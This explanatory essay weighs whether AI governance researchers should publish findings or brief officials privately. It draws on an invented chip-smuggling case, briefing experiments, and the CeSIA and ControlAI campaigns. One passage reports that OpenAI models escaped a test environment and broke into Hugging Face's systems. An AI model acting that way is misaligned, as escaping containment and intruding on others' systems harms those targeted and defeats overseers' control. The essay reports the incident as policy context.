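# Publishing AI governance research or briefing officials in private

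## The channels between a public report and a private briefing

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage artificial intelligence, including which rules to write, how to enforce them, and what to do when a system causes harm. Think tanks, universities and advocacy groups do much of it, and they usually hope to influence officials. An official here is anyone in government who can act on advice, including ministers, legislators, regulators, civil servants and their staff. Researchers publish some of this work and share some only with the officials concerned, on paper or in a meeting.

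An invented case shows the options. A researcher at a think tank studies the American export controls on AI chips, which require companies to get a government licence before sending the most advanced processors to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces the rules, which change often. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November another rule, summarized in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), extended the controls to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in China.

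A hypothetical researcher finds a gap in enforcement: inspectors visit a foreign data centre once, soon after the chips arrive, and never return. From company registers, shipping records and resale listings, she concludes that several resellers wait for the visit and then sell the servers to buyers in China. An employee of one distributor confirms this and gives her serial numbers after she promises to keep the employee's name secret. She now knows that the gap exists and how resellers use it, and she has evidence and a remedy, which is a second, unannounced visit. The smuggling itself is real. New Kerala (2026), an Indian news site, reported in June that David Peters, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, said chip smuggling was going on when lawmakers asked him about it.

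### Seven channels

A public report is work that anyone can read, under its authors' names. The nearest real counterpart to the chip finding is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used press investigations and their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips, and they explained their method in an appendix. They also wrote openly about the enforcer's weaknesses, including that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They did not have what they called "detailed data", the names and serial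 numbers that would lead directly to enforcement action. The invented researcher has some of that data, so their example resolves only part of her problem.

A published policy memo is just as open, but its author addresses it to particular agencies and writes mostly about what they should do. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes many. One, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), concerns an executive order that sets up classified government tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. It describes the problem and then makes two recommendations, one to the Defense Department and one to the federal standards agency, with a first-year cost of roughly $30–75 million for the first. A memo on the chip gap would name BIS, propose the second visit and estimate its cost. The same organization can use several public forms. The Institute for AI Policy and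 Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, has published research reports, policy memos for Congress and copies of its formal comments to BIS on proposed rules.

A draft for limited circulation goes to chosen readers, who often promise not to pass it on. The least restrictive form is expert review before publication. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London describes a public report on AI and bioterrorism reviewed by six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). For the chip finding, the readers might be a former licensing officer and a customs lawyer.

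A private memo is a written analysis that a researcher sends to named officials without publishing it. Charbel-Raphael (2026), co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* that memos and letters, each aimed at a single policymaker, make up 70% of the center's work. In this case, the memo might be two pages to the Assistant Secretary with the serial numbers attached.

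A closed briefing is an oral presentation to officials with no press or public present. It produces less of a written record, and the officials can question the researcher on the spot.

A roundtable brings more people into the discussion, often under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended. GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held one in September 2025, with 10–15 experts, on Britain's position in international AI affairs. The Rule does not keep the content secret, so if the researcher explains the resellers' method at a roundtable, anyone present may repeat it the next day. Chatham House, the London policy institute that gave the Rule its name, treats an "off the record" meeting as the stricter option, in which nobody may report what was said. People understand that phrase differently, so participants need to agree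 on the exact terms beforehand.

Only readers with a security clearance and an official need may see a classified study. An outside researcher normally cannot choose this channel alone, since an agency has to commission the work or take it over. Classified work is also difficult to check. The FAS memo objects that AI developers cannot examine the government's classified tests or verify that agencies apply them consistently across firms. Classification can also keep a finding from the people who need it. CNAS (2025) argued on the legal site Lawfare that BIS needs more secure facilities and classified workstations, so some of the staff who would act on a classified chip study might struggle to open it.

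Four questions describe these channels better than a single scale from open to closed: who may know the content, who may know its author, when they may know, and who can check it. The Chatham House Rule, for example, does not fit on such a scale because it lets participants share what was said but not who said it.

| Channel | Who may know the content | Who may know the author | When | Who can check it |
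|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone | Anyone | From publication | Anyone with the skill |
| Published policy memo | Anyone | Anyone | From publication, often timed to a decision | Anyone, from a shorter account of the evidence |
| Limited-circulation draft | Chosen readers | The same readers | Before any wider release | The same readers |
| Private memo | Named officials and those they show it to | The same people | When the author sends it | Those officials and their staff |
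| Closed briefing | Those in the room and colleagues they tell | The same people | At the meeting | Those in the room, by asking |
| Chatham House Rule roundtable | Anyone the participants tell | Participants only | From the meeting on | Participants; others cannot trace a claim to its source |
| Classified study | Cleared readers with a need | Usually the same readers | Until declassification | Cleared reviewers |

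These are the usual terms, and people break them. An official can forward a private memo, and a draft can leak.

The last two questions get too little attention. On timing, one IAPS memo proposes that Congress set up an early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities, so that defenders have as long as possible to respond before the information becomes public. The chip researcher could likewise give BIS some months to add the second visit before she publishes. But findings can become outdated during a delay. A paper on how Chinese companies rent restricted chips in overseas data centres would have needed rewriting after the rule of November 2026.

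In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist published an estimate that a concerted smuggling effort, if one took place, had a 50% chance of moving more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Anyone can now compare that with their later median of 140,000 and ask why the two differ so much. If they had sent the first estimate to BIS in a private memo, only they and the bureau could have made the comparison.

### Who receives the finding

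The executive applies and enforces the rules, and often writes the details. The legislature passes laws, approves budgets and questions the executive. Grunewald and Fist divided their recommendations between the two. BIS could use its existing powers to make companies report each export or change of ownership of a controlled chip, but only Congress could authorize rewards for whistleblowers or raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested. The second visit in the invented case needs an order from BIS, and probably money from Congress.

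The office that issues a rule may not be the one that wrote it. BIS issued the November 2026 rule on remote access, but the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A researcher who had sent a private memo on remote access to BIS alone might have missed the people drafting the text. A finding given to a legislator can become a public question that the agency has to answer. That same month, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Secretary that his department had delayed restrictions on a Singapore company despite repeated warnings, and MeriTalk reported the letter.

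Rank matters in a similar way. The Assistant Secretary can order more inspections but has little time to read. A staff analyst can compare the serial numbers with the bureau's records, and may well write the page the Assistant Secretary reads.

How a researcher approaches policymakers depends on how many of them there are. Charbel-Raphael writes that perhaps three or four people in an executive matter on AI and that they all know one another, so a bad first meeting can end a researcher's access to all of them. He advises newcomers to begin by helping with whatever the official is working on that month and to raise their own concerns later. A parliament has hundreds of members, and a researcher who fails with one can try another, so a blunt, prepared message is less risky there.

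ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has followed this second pattern in the British legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 initial briefings, 126 of them directly to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers the early part of the campaign, ControlAI's adviser García Martínez reports that writing to members without an introduction took little effort and worked better than he had expected. Many members valued the 45-minute briefings because they had few staff to research the subject for them, and about one in three went on to support the group's statement.

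Both are practitioners' accounts of their own methods, and neither has a comparison group, so they are weak evidence about which approach changes policy. The argument from numbers depends on the country, though not on whether those methods worked. Charbel-Raphael prefers the executive in France, where the president's office and a few ministries decide most AI questions, and accepts that briefing members of parliament makes more sense in Britain, where pressure from ordinary members can force a government to act.

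### Three separate choices

Researchers face up to three decisions, though people often speak of going public or going private as a single choice: whether to brief officials, whether to publish, and, if they have briefed, whether to disclose the briefing. This leaves six possible combinations, including neither briefing nor publishing.

Organizations differ widely in how much they disclose about their private work. In July 2026, researchers from the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. The school announced the briefing the same week in *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). ControlAI says on its website that it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, and it names lawmakers who support its campaign.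 GovAI gave the date, subject and approximate size of its closed roundtable but did not list the participants, which the Rule would have forbidden. CeSIA discloses what share of its work is private but does not mention most of the individual memos.

For the chip researcher, both options in the third choice have drawbacks. If she announces that she has briefed BIS, the resellers learn that inspectors may be coming back. But if she publishes a report calling for a larger BIS budget without disclosing that she advised the bureau, her readers lack a fact they would want when judging the report.

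All the main reasons for withholding apply to her case. A step-by-step account of how resellers evade inspection would help others do the same, which makes it an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. If BIS is negotiating new inspections with a foreign government, publicity could reduce both sides' negotiating room, the freedom to change their positions before those positions become public. Officials may admit in private that they have too few inspectors but deny it to a reporter. If her report embarrasses the bureau, it may withdraw her access, its willingness to meet her, answer her questions and consult her again. She also made a promise to the distributor's employee, whom the serial numbers alone might identify.

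Keeping the analysis private also has costs. Outsiders cannot find mistakes in analysis they never see, so BIS may send its few officers to the wrong data centres. Nobody outside government can tell who shaped the policy, or hold the bureau responsible for a warning it ignored. Other researchers, chip companies and allied governments cannot build on work they do not know exists, and some will spend months finding the same gap again.

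## What private briefings achieve, and why access depends on discretion

Researchers who keep work private usually expect more influence over officials in return. Economists and political scientists have measured part of that influence in field experiments, by briefing randomly chosen politicians and comparing what they did with what the others did. The experiments dealt with tax reminders, veterans' benefits and money for colleges, not AI, so an AI researcher has to judge how far the results apply.

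### Briefing mayors and legislators

The largest experiment took place in Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which held a training convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at the convention, but not the other 937, to an extra session on raising local tax revenue. In the session, a local instructor spent half an hour on a single cheap policy, sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay on time. She explained how much such letters had raised payment in earlier trials, took questions for 15 minutes and gave each mayor a printed brief.

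Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know each mayor's group phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7% did. Hjort and colleagues estimated that attendance raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because mayors who choose to attend a talk on taxes may be the ones who would have sent the letters anyway. They then scaled the difference up to allow for invited mayors who stayed away. Multiplying the resulting 10.3 points by the 37.9% attendance rate undoes that scaling and gives the effect of an invitation, about 3.9 points. This number is more useful to an organization planning a series of briefings, because it will also spend time on officials who never turn up. That is about 26 invitations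 for each additional municipality that sends the letters.

The estimate is not very precise. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might have moved the result, is 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20 points.

It is also unclear what persuaded the mayors. They may have responded to the evidence, or simply copied a cheap idea they heard about. Reminders were already fairly familiar, since a third of the control group used them, and the session had no effect on the use of discounts and similar rewards for paying taxes on time. Both facts make it less likely that the session just drew attention to taxes. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same people, with no research behind it, might have worked as well. If so, their result shows the influence of trusted messengers more than that of research.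 The hosts were the mayors' own confederation and well-known universities, and a think tank that officials have never heard of might have less influence.

In a companion experiment on how officials weigh evidence, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the effect of a preschool programme, and then showed them the result of a real study. On average the officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, though roughly a quarter did not change their estimate. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by enough. One study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, but the officials gave it less than twice the weight. This is a concern for private memos that only the official reviews, because the official may give a small study too much weight.

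The closest match to a closed briefing comes from an American state legislature. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in which a staffer of the Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs, briefed legislators one at a time. The staffer was Zelizer himself, working as the caucus intern, as he explains in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 pending bills. Zelizer briefed each legislator in person on four randomly chosen bills, with a one-page report on each, and used the other twelve for comparison.

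Legislators cosponsored, or publicly added their names in support of, 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the rest. After allowing for differences between bills and between legislators, he estimated that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. This is an increase of about 60% and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was about the same for bills that reached a floor debate, where every member would have heard of them, so the briefings probably did more than make legislators aware of the bills.

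One of the 16 bills had a drafting error so serious that powerful interest groups opposed it, and the briefings covered it critically. Among legislators Zelizer had not briefed about the error, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. The sponsor had corrected the bill by then, so the briefed legislators seem to have judged it by an error it no longer contained. Zelizer singled out this one bill after the fact and warns against relying on the result. But it suggests that a private warning can keep influencing officials after the problem is fixed, so the chip researcher from the previous section would need to tell BIS promptly if she found a mistake in her serial numbers.

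The briefer's one-page reports had little competition in this legislature, which had no committee on veterans' affairs and no lobbyist for veterans among the 579 registered there. Lawmakers who deal with AI, by contrast, hear from many companies and campaign groups. The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the bill sponsor's other proposals. At an average level of agreement with the sponsor, the rate of support rose from 5.1% to 10.7%, but legislators who had little in common with the sponsor hardly responded.

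The information spread beyond the legislators who were briefed. Many legislators shared office suites, and Zelizer used this to study the spread, combining his data with a second experiment from the following year. Legislators cosponsored a bill 10.4% of the time when neither they nor their officemate had a briefing on it. When only their officemate had one, the rate was 19.1%, almost as high as the 20.8% for legislators who had the briefing themselves. This spread helps researchers who want a finding to reach more legislators, but it is a problem when the finding needs to stay confidential.

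### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

Zelizer worked inside the legislature, but most AI governance researchers are outsiders. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with people trying to influence legislation from outside. The most informative one took place during that second year in the same legislature and covered 81 members and 16 veterans' bills. Some members were briefed by the caucus staffer, and others got the same information from a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there and still attended committee and caucus meetings. Both met members face to face, and nearly all of their meetings went ahead.

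Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills in the staffer's briefings, 13.5% of those in the advocate's, and 16.3% of those in neither. Most of the staffer's 10-point lead over the control group was due to chance, because two bills that nearly everyone liked happened to appear disproportionately often in his briefings. When Camp and colleagues compared support within each bill, his estimated effect shrank to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

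Camp and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, and suggest that he had more credibility than the advocate. The adjusted numbers only weakly support this. The difference between the staffer's 4.0 and the advocate's −1.2 is 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if the two errors are independent. The better reason to believe in the staffer's effect is that it is close to the 5.0 points Zelizer had found a year earlier. It is still reasonable to guess that outsiders do worse.

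The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent a research sheet to randomly chosen legislators, hoping they would tweet their support for college funding, but hardly any did. In two of the experiments, the control group also received an email asking for a tweet, and adding the research sheet to that request had no measurable effect.

The table sets the estimates side by side. The ranges are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

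| Who gave the information | Study | Support without it | Estimated effect, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor at a mayors' convention | Hjort and colleagues | 31.7% | +10.3 for each mayor attending | −0.1 to 20.7 |
| Caucus staffer, in person, first year | Zelizer | 8.1% | +5.0 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| Caucus staffer, in person, second year | Camp and colleagues | 16.3% | +4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
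| Citizen advocate, in person | Camp and colleagues | 16.3% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| College lobbyist, by email, 2016 | Camp and colleagues | 2.9% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | Camp and colleagues | 3.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| Trade association president, by email, 2018 | Camp and colleagues | 0% | 0.0 | Nobody tweeted |

Only Zelizer's first experiment found an effect clearly distinguishable from zero. But the lobbyists' failures are weaker evidence against private briefings than they look, because their information arrived when the bills were largely final. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while the text is still being drafted, and a private memo to an agency often arrives then. Personal contact may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed legislators'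 positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by making the same case in the capitol building.

These results suggest that the chip researcher should look for an insider to present her finding. A staff analyst at BIS who has checked the serial numbers against the bureau's records may persuade the Assistant Secretary more easily than she can.

### Briefing does not require secrecy

All these researchers compared politicians who had a briefing with politicians who did not, and none compared a secret memo with a published one. In Brazil, the trials the instructor described were already in the academic literature, the mayors took the brief home, and those who skipped the session later received a link to it by email. In the state legislature, Zelizer drew on the state code, the legislature's fiscal office, and reports by federal agencies and academics, and the bills were public. His contribution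 was to select the important points and explain them to busy legislators.

The experiments therefore support briefing officials, but not withholding the work from everyone else. As far as this evidence goes, an organization could publish a finding, brief the responsible official later that day, and expect the same effect.

Researchers could test the value of secrecy by sending the same memo to two randomly chosen groups of officials, telling one group that nobody else would see it and the other that it would appear online in a month, and then counting the replies, meetings and changes in policy. Secrecy might help because officials can act without seeming to give in to public criticism, but it might also hurt because they may trust a claim more if other experts will get to check it. Without such a test, the case for keeping research private has to rest on arguments and on the experience of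 people who do this work.

### The access argument

The main argument from experience is about access. Charbel-Raphael, whose French centre CeSIA keeps most of its work private, describes three stances a researcher can take with an official. The "bazooka" delivers a blunt, prepared message. The "useful assistant" first helps with the official's own work, perhaps with a short note on a puzzling question or a useful introduction. Over weeks or months, the official may begin to call with questions, and the assistant becomes a "trusted advisor" whose warnings the official takes seriously.

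Charbel-Raphael says that insiders keep their work invisible because they want a trusted channel, and that private notes are necessary for becoming an adviser. He gives little argument for the second claim, but his example of a typical note helps explain it. In the note, the adviser tells an official that they can support some measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same framing. Publishing such a note would embarrass the official, who would then be unlikely to ask for another.

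This is a good reason to keep quiet about political advice and about what officials ask or admit, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the research. Suppose the Assistant Secretary tells the chip researcher which foreign governments refuse a second inspection. If the researcher publishes that, she has broken a confidence and can expect no more meetings. But a report on the resellers based on shipping records and company registers reveals nothing that BIS told her. The bureau may still resent the report and cut her off. If she holds it back for that reason, she should admit to herself that she is sparing the bureau criticism.

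CeSIA does both public and private work. Charbel-Raphael initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, and his centre still advises ministries. The centre also has a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines for AI by nine to one, which he values because he can use it to tell a political adviser that the position is safe. He recommends publishing enough to earn standing and then stopping, which implies that researchers need some public work to gain access to officials.

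He also has evidence that publishing alone does not reach officials, which, like the experiments, is a reason to brief them. When CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts, it found that most of the likes came from people already in its community and that only direct messages had reached policymakers.

CeSIA's private work has influenced a UNESCO report and the G7's Hiroshima process. The UNESCO working group's draft, on red lines for AI, covered forbidden uses of AI but not forbidden behaviour by AI systems, such as escaping human control. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on behaviour, which the group accepted. CeSIA also helped to write the questions that the Hiroshima process puts to AI companies, and added questions on whistleblower protection and on the level at which a risk becomes unreasonable. The companies' answers to these will be public.

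People in the room could confirm or deny these specific claims. His wider claim is harder to assess. He lists about a dozen important events in AI governance, including the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and credits them to people the public has not heard of. He adds that CeSIA was not in the room for the vast majority of these events. A colleague of his suggested that outside pressure had made it possible for insiders to push at all, and he partly agrees. The list makes it plausible that private work was involved in these outcomes, but it doesn't show how much was due to that work and how much to the public campaigns and press coverage around it.

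Charbel-Raphael reports several objections to his own approach. A serious one is that access to the executive is fragile, because it depends on who holds a few posts and can disappear on election day. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, by the end of July 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, who had given his AI minister a place at cabinet. A researcher whose contacts had all worked for the previous prime minister would have had to start again, and if the work had stayed in private memos, the new officials would have had no public report to read.

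The other objection is that insiders give only advice that is already acceptable. Charbel-Raphael measures his success largely by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI replies that officials cite language they were already comfortable with, so a high count may mean that the adviser has adapted to the officials' views. The UNESCO case is some evidence against this, because CeSIA added a subject missing from the draft. Charbel-Raphael also defends modest proposals such as mandatory incident reporting because they can pass, whereas campaigners who hold out for a moratorium may get nothing.

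He accepts, though, that an adviser who never explains the risks as they see them becomes a sycophant. It is hard to know when to speak, because each month of useful help makes the relationship more valuable and gives the adviser more to lose by delivering an unwelcome message. An adviser can put it off for years and have a sensible reason every time. A researcher who takes this route could decide at the start what they intend to say and by when, and tell a colleague who will hold them to it.

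### Private meetings, public positions

ControlAI also briefs lawmakers in private, but at the end it asks each of them to sign a public statement. Signatories declare that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The statement also repeats a warning from scientists and AI executives about human extinction. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page invites members of Parliament to have their "name and face appear here".

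García Martínez, who leads the briefings, explains the reasoning in ControlAI's account of the campaign. A public signature can be verified, and it shows other lawmakers that a colleague takes the problem seriously. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they had nobody to follow. After 40 or 50, the work became easier, as supporters introduced the group to colleagues and lawmakers saw people they trusted on the list. Private memos could not have built support this way, because no lawmaker would have known what the others thought.

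The campaign is also some evidence against excessive caution. Before it began, several staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to a text containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had done so. García Martínez advises giving every audience the same message, because a group that changes its story will be found out. A group that follows this advice has much less need for confidentiality, since nothing it says in a meeting would embarrass it in a newspaper.

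The fullest assessment of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by the user lgonza. It reports more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work. The conversion rate was about 48.5%, counting only politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures. About 45 supporters must therefore have signed by email or before their meeting had properly started, so their signatures cannot be credited directly to the briefings.

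The evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which also commented on the draft. They disclose all this and conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it had recruited parliamentarians unusually fast. It gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that asked for a similar commitment on a far more familiar subject. The comparison provides less evidence about results. The most successful of these campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, began in 2005 and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. It worked mainly by getting around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Support in a legislature also does not always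 last. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but had 49 after the 2024 election.

Open campaigning has not shut ControlAI out of government. The group says it has presented a draft bill to the Prime Minister's office. Its head, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both American parties. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. But most of its British contacts are ordinary members of Parliament, and the evaluators found about one recorded meeting with a minister, against at least 530 for the AI industry. It is unclear from these figures whether the gap is due to the group's blunt public message or simply its size.

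Changing policy also takes much more than a signature. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped draft. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch". At the end of July, Ahmed put the number of supporters at more than 125, about the same as in May.

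In September, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and links it to several recent incidents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that American legislators proposed a similar ban in the same period. These events make it hard to say how much the briefings contributed. Charbel-Raphael thinks that Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, did more to alert people than any open letter had.

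A week after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter had fewer signatories than a statement in May, which 93 Westminster politicians signed, but it asked for more, because the May statement called for regulation without mentioning a ban. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq thought this one was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing.

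## Judging whether publication would do harm

Officials can act on published findings, so an organization that keeps a finding from the public needs a reason other than influencing officials. The most serious reason is that publication would help someone do harm. This is also hard for outsiders to challenge, because they cannot judge the danger of work they have not seen.

### Hazards in policy research

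*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, regardless of who suffers the harm. Bostrom points out that a criminal in hiding faces an information hazard, because somebody may report where he is. In the invented chip case, a report that leads inspectors to the resellers is a hazard to the resellers. A researcher who calls a finding hazardous therefore has to say whom it would hurt and whether they deserve protection.

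Bostrom lists about 30 kinds of hazard, down to the risk of hearing how a film ends. Governance researchers mostly meet three.

A data hazard comes from specific information that someone can use directly, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An example in policy research would be a detailed account of how to get a forbidden shipment past one country's customs checks. Most governance papers contain nothing this specific.

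An attention hazard can arise even if every fact is already public. People who want to do harm must search many possible methods for a good one, and a report can shorten that search. A ranking of the ten weakest points in a country's oversight of AI companies might do this, even if the author took all ten from newspapers. Bostrom notes that the better defenders become at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. But hiding an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

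In a signalling hazard, the risk comes from what a publication reveals about its sender. In Bostrom's mild example, serious academics avoid some topics because working on them would make them look like cranks. The stakes can be higher in governance research. Suppose an institute funded by a defence ministry publishes a plan for taking over private AI laboratories in a crisis. A rival government may conclude that the ministry is preparing to do this and speed up its own military AI programme, even if the author never spoke to an official. Removing technical detail from the plan would not help, because the rival is reacting to who published it.

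Bostrom set out to catalogue hazards and did not try to estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks the best response is often to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. An organization still needs some way to identify the exceptions.

### Five questions to ask before publishing

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote it after a dispute about GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared misuse. Several critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned with technical AI research, but most of the factors they list also apply to research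 on policy. They can be turned into five questions, best asked in this order:

1. Who could misuse the finding?
2. What would it add to what they already know?
3. How soon would they find it unaided?
4. Who could fix the problem?
5. Would those people need the public version to do so?

Often research has no plausible attacker, as with a comparison of how three countries fund their AI regulators, and its author can publish it without going further. Otherwise, Shevlane and Dafoe expect the greatest benefit to go to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A large smuggling ring has probably already noticed that inspectors never return to a data centre, and a lone opportunist could not set one up. The chip researcher should worry most about firms in between, such as a reseller that already runs servers abroad but has never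 thought of waiting for the inspector to leave. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, since it is easy to say that a foreign intelligence service knows everything already.

Only a small part of a report may be new. Most of what the chip researcher would write about shell companies and resale listings has been in print for years. The only new fact is that inspectors visit once and do not come back. This fact is hard to separate from her recommendation of a second, unannounced visit. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge to improve an attack. An attentive smuggler would infer from the recommendation that there is no second visit now, even if the researcher left out every detail of the resellers' method.

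How soon attackers would find it unaided depends on their skill and on how freely they talk to each other. Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because if everyone expects someone else to publish, everything gets published. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to adopt. This rule is sensible for setting norms but can be too strict in a single case. If another think tank has already sent the same finding to the printer, the chip researcher protects nobody by holding hers back, and would do better to phone the other think tank.

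Software flaws are comparatively safe to disclose because the manufacturer can often fix them within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Other weaknesses can't be fixed this way. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He conceded that only giving up master keys would fully prevent the attack, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that technical AI research is less safe to disclose than software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

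Governance findings fall all along this range. A gap in one agency's procedure is fairly close to a software flaw, since BIS can order second visits without anyone replacing a lock. But this gap takes longer to fix than a software flaw, because the bureau needs inspectors and the consent of foreign governments.

The need for a public version depends largely on how many people would have to help fix the problem. BIS already knows its own inspection schedule but lacks evidence that resellers exploit it, which the researcher can supply in a private memo. But some remedies that Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025 call for chip companies and their distributors to check customers more carefully, for chip designers to add software that verifies a chip's location, and for Congress to provide funding. Nobody can brief all these people in secret. Publicity may also attract defenders the researcher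 has never heard of.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately limited their framework to security, leaving out the benefits of open research for science, economic growth and public accountability. A publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may therefore still be worth releasing.

### The chip gap in numbers

The questions about timing are easier to answer with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose BIS needs six months to introduce second visits once it learns of the problem, and smugglers who do not know about the gap have a 5% chance each month of finding it unaided. Nobody has measured either figure.

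The chance that the smugglers have found the gap after *n* months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26% by month 6 and, if nobody acts, 71% by month 24. If the researcher publishes now, we assume that every smuggler reads her report at once and that BIS starts work the same day. The table compares her options over two years. The last column gives the average number of months the additional smugglers can use the gap. This average includes the cases in which they never find it and counts the month of discovery as a full month.

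| Choice | Chance that other smugglers learn of the gap while it is open | Average months they can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100% | 6 |
| Brief BIS now, publish after the fix | 26% | 1 |
| Brief BIS, never publish, BIS acts | 26% | 1 |
| Brief BIS, never publish, BIS does nothing | 71% | 10.5 |
| Tell nobody | 71% | 10.5 |

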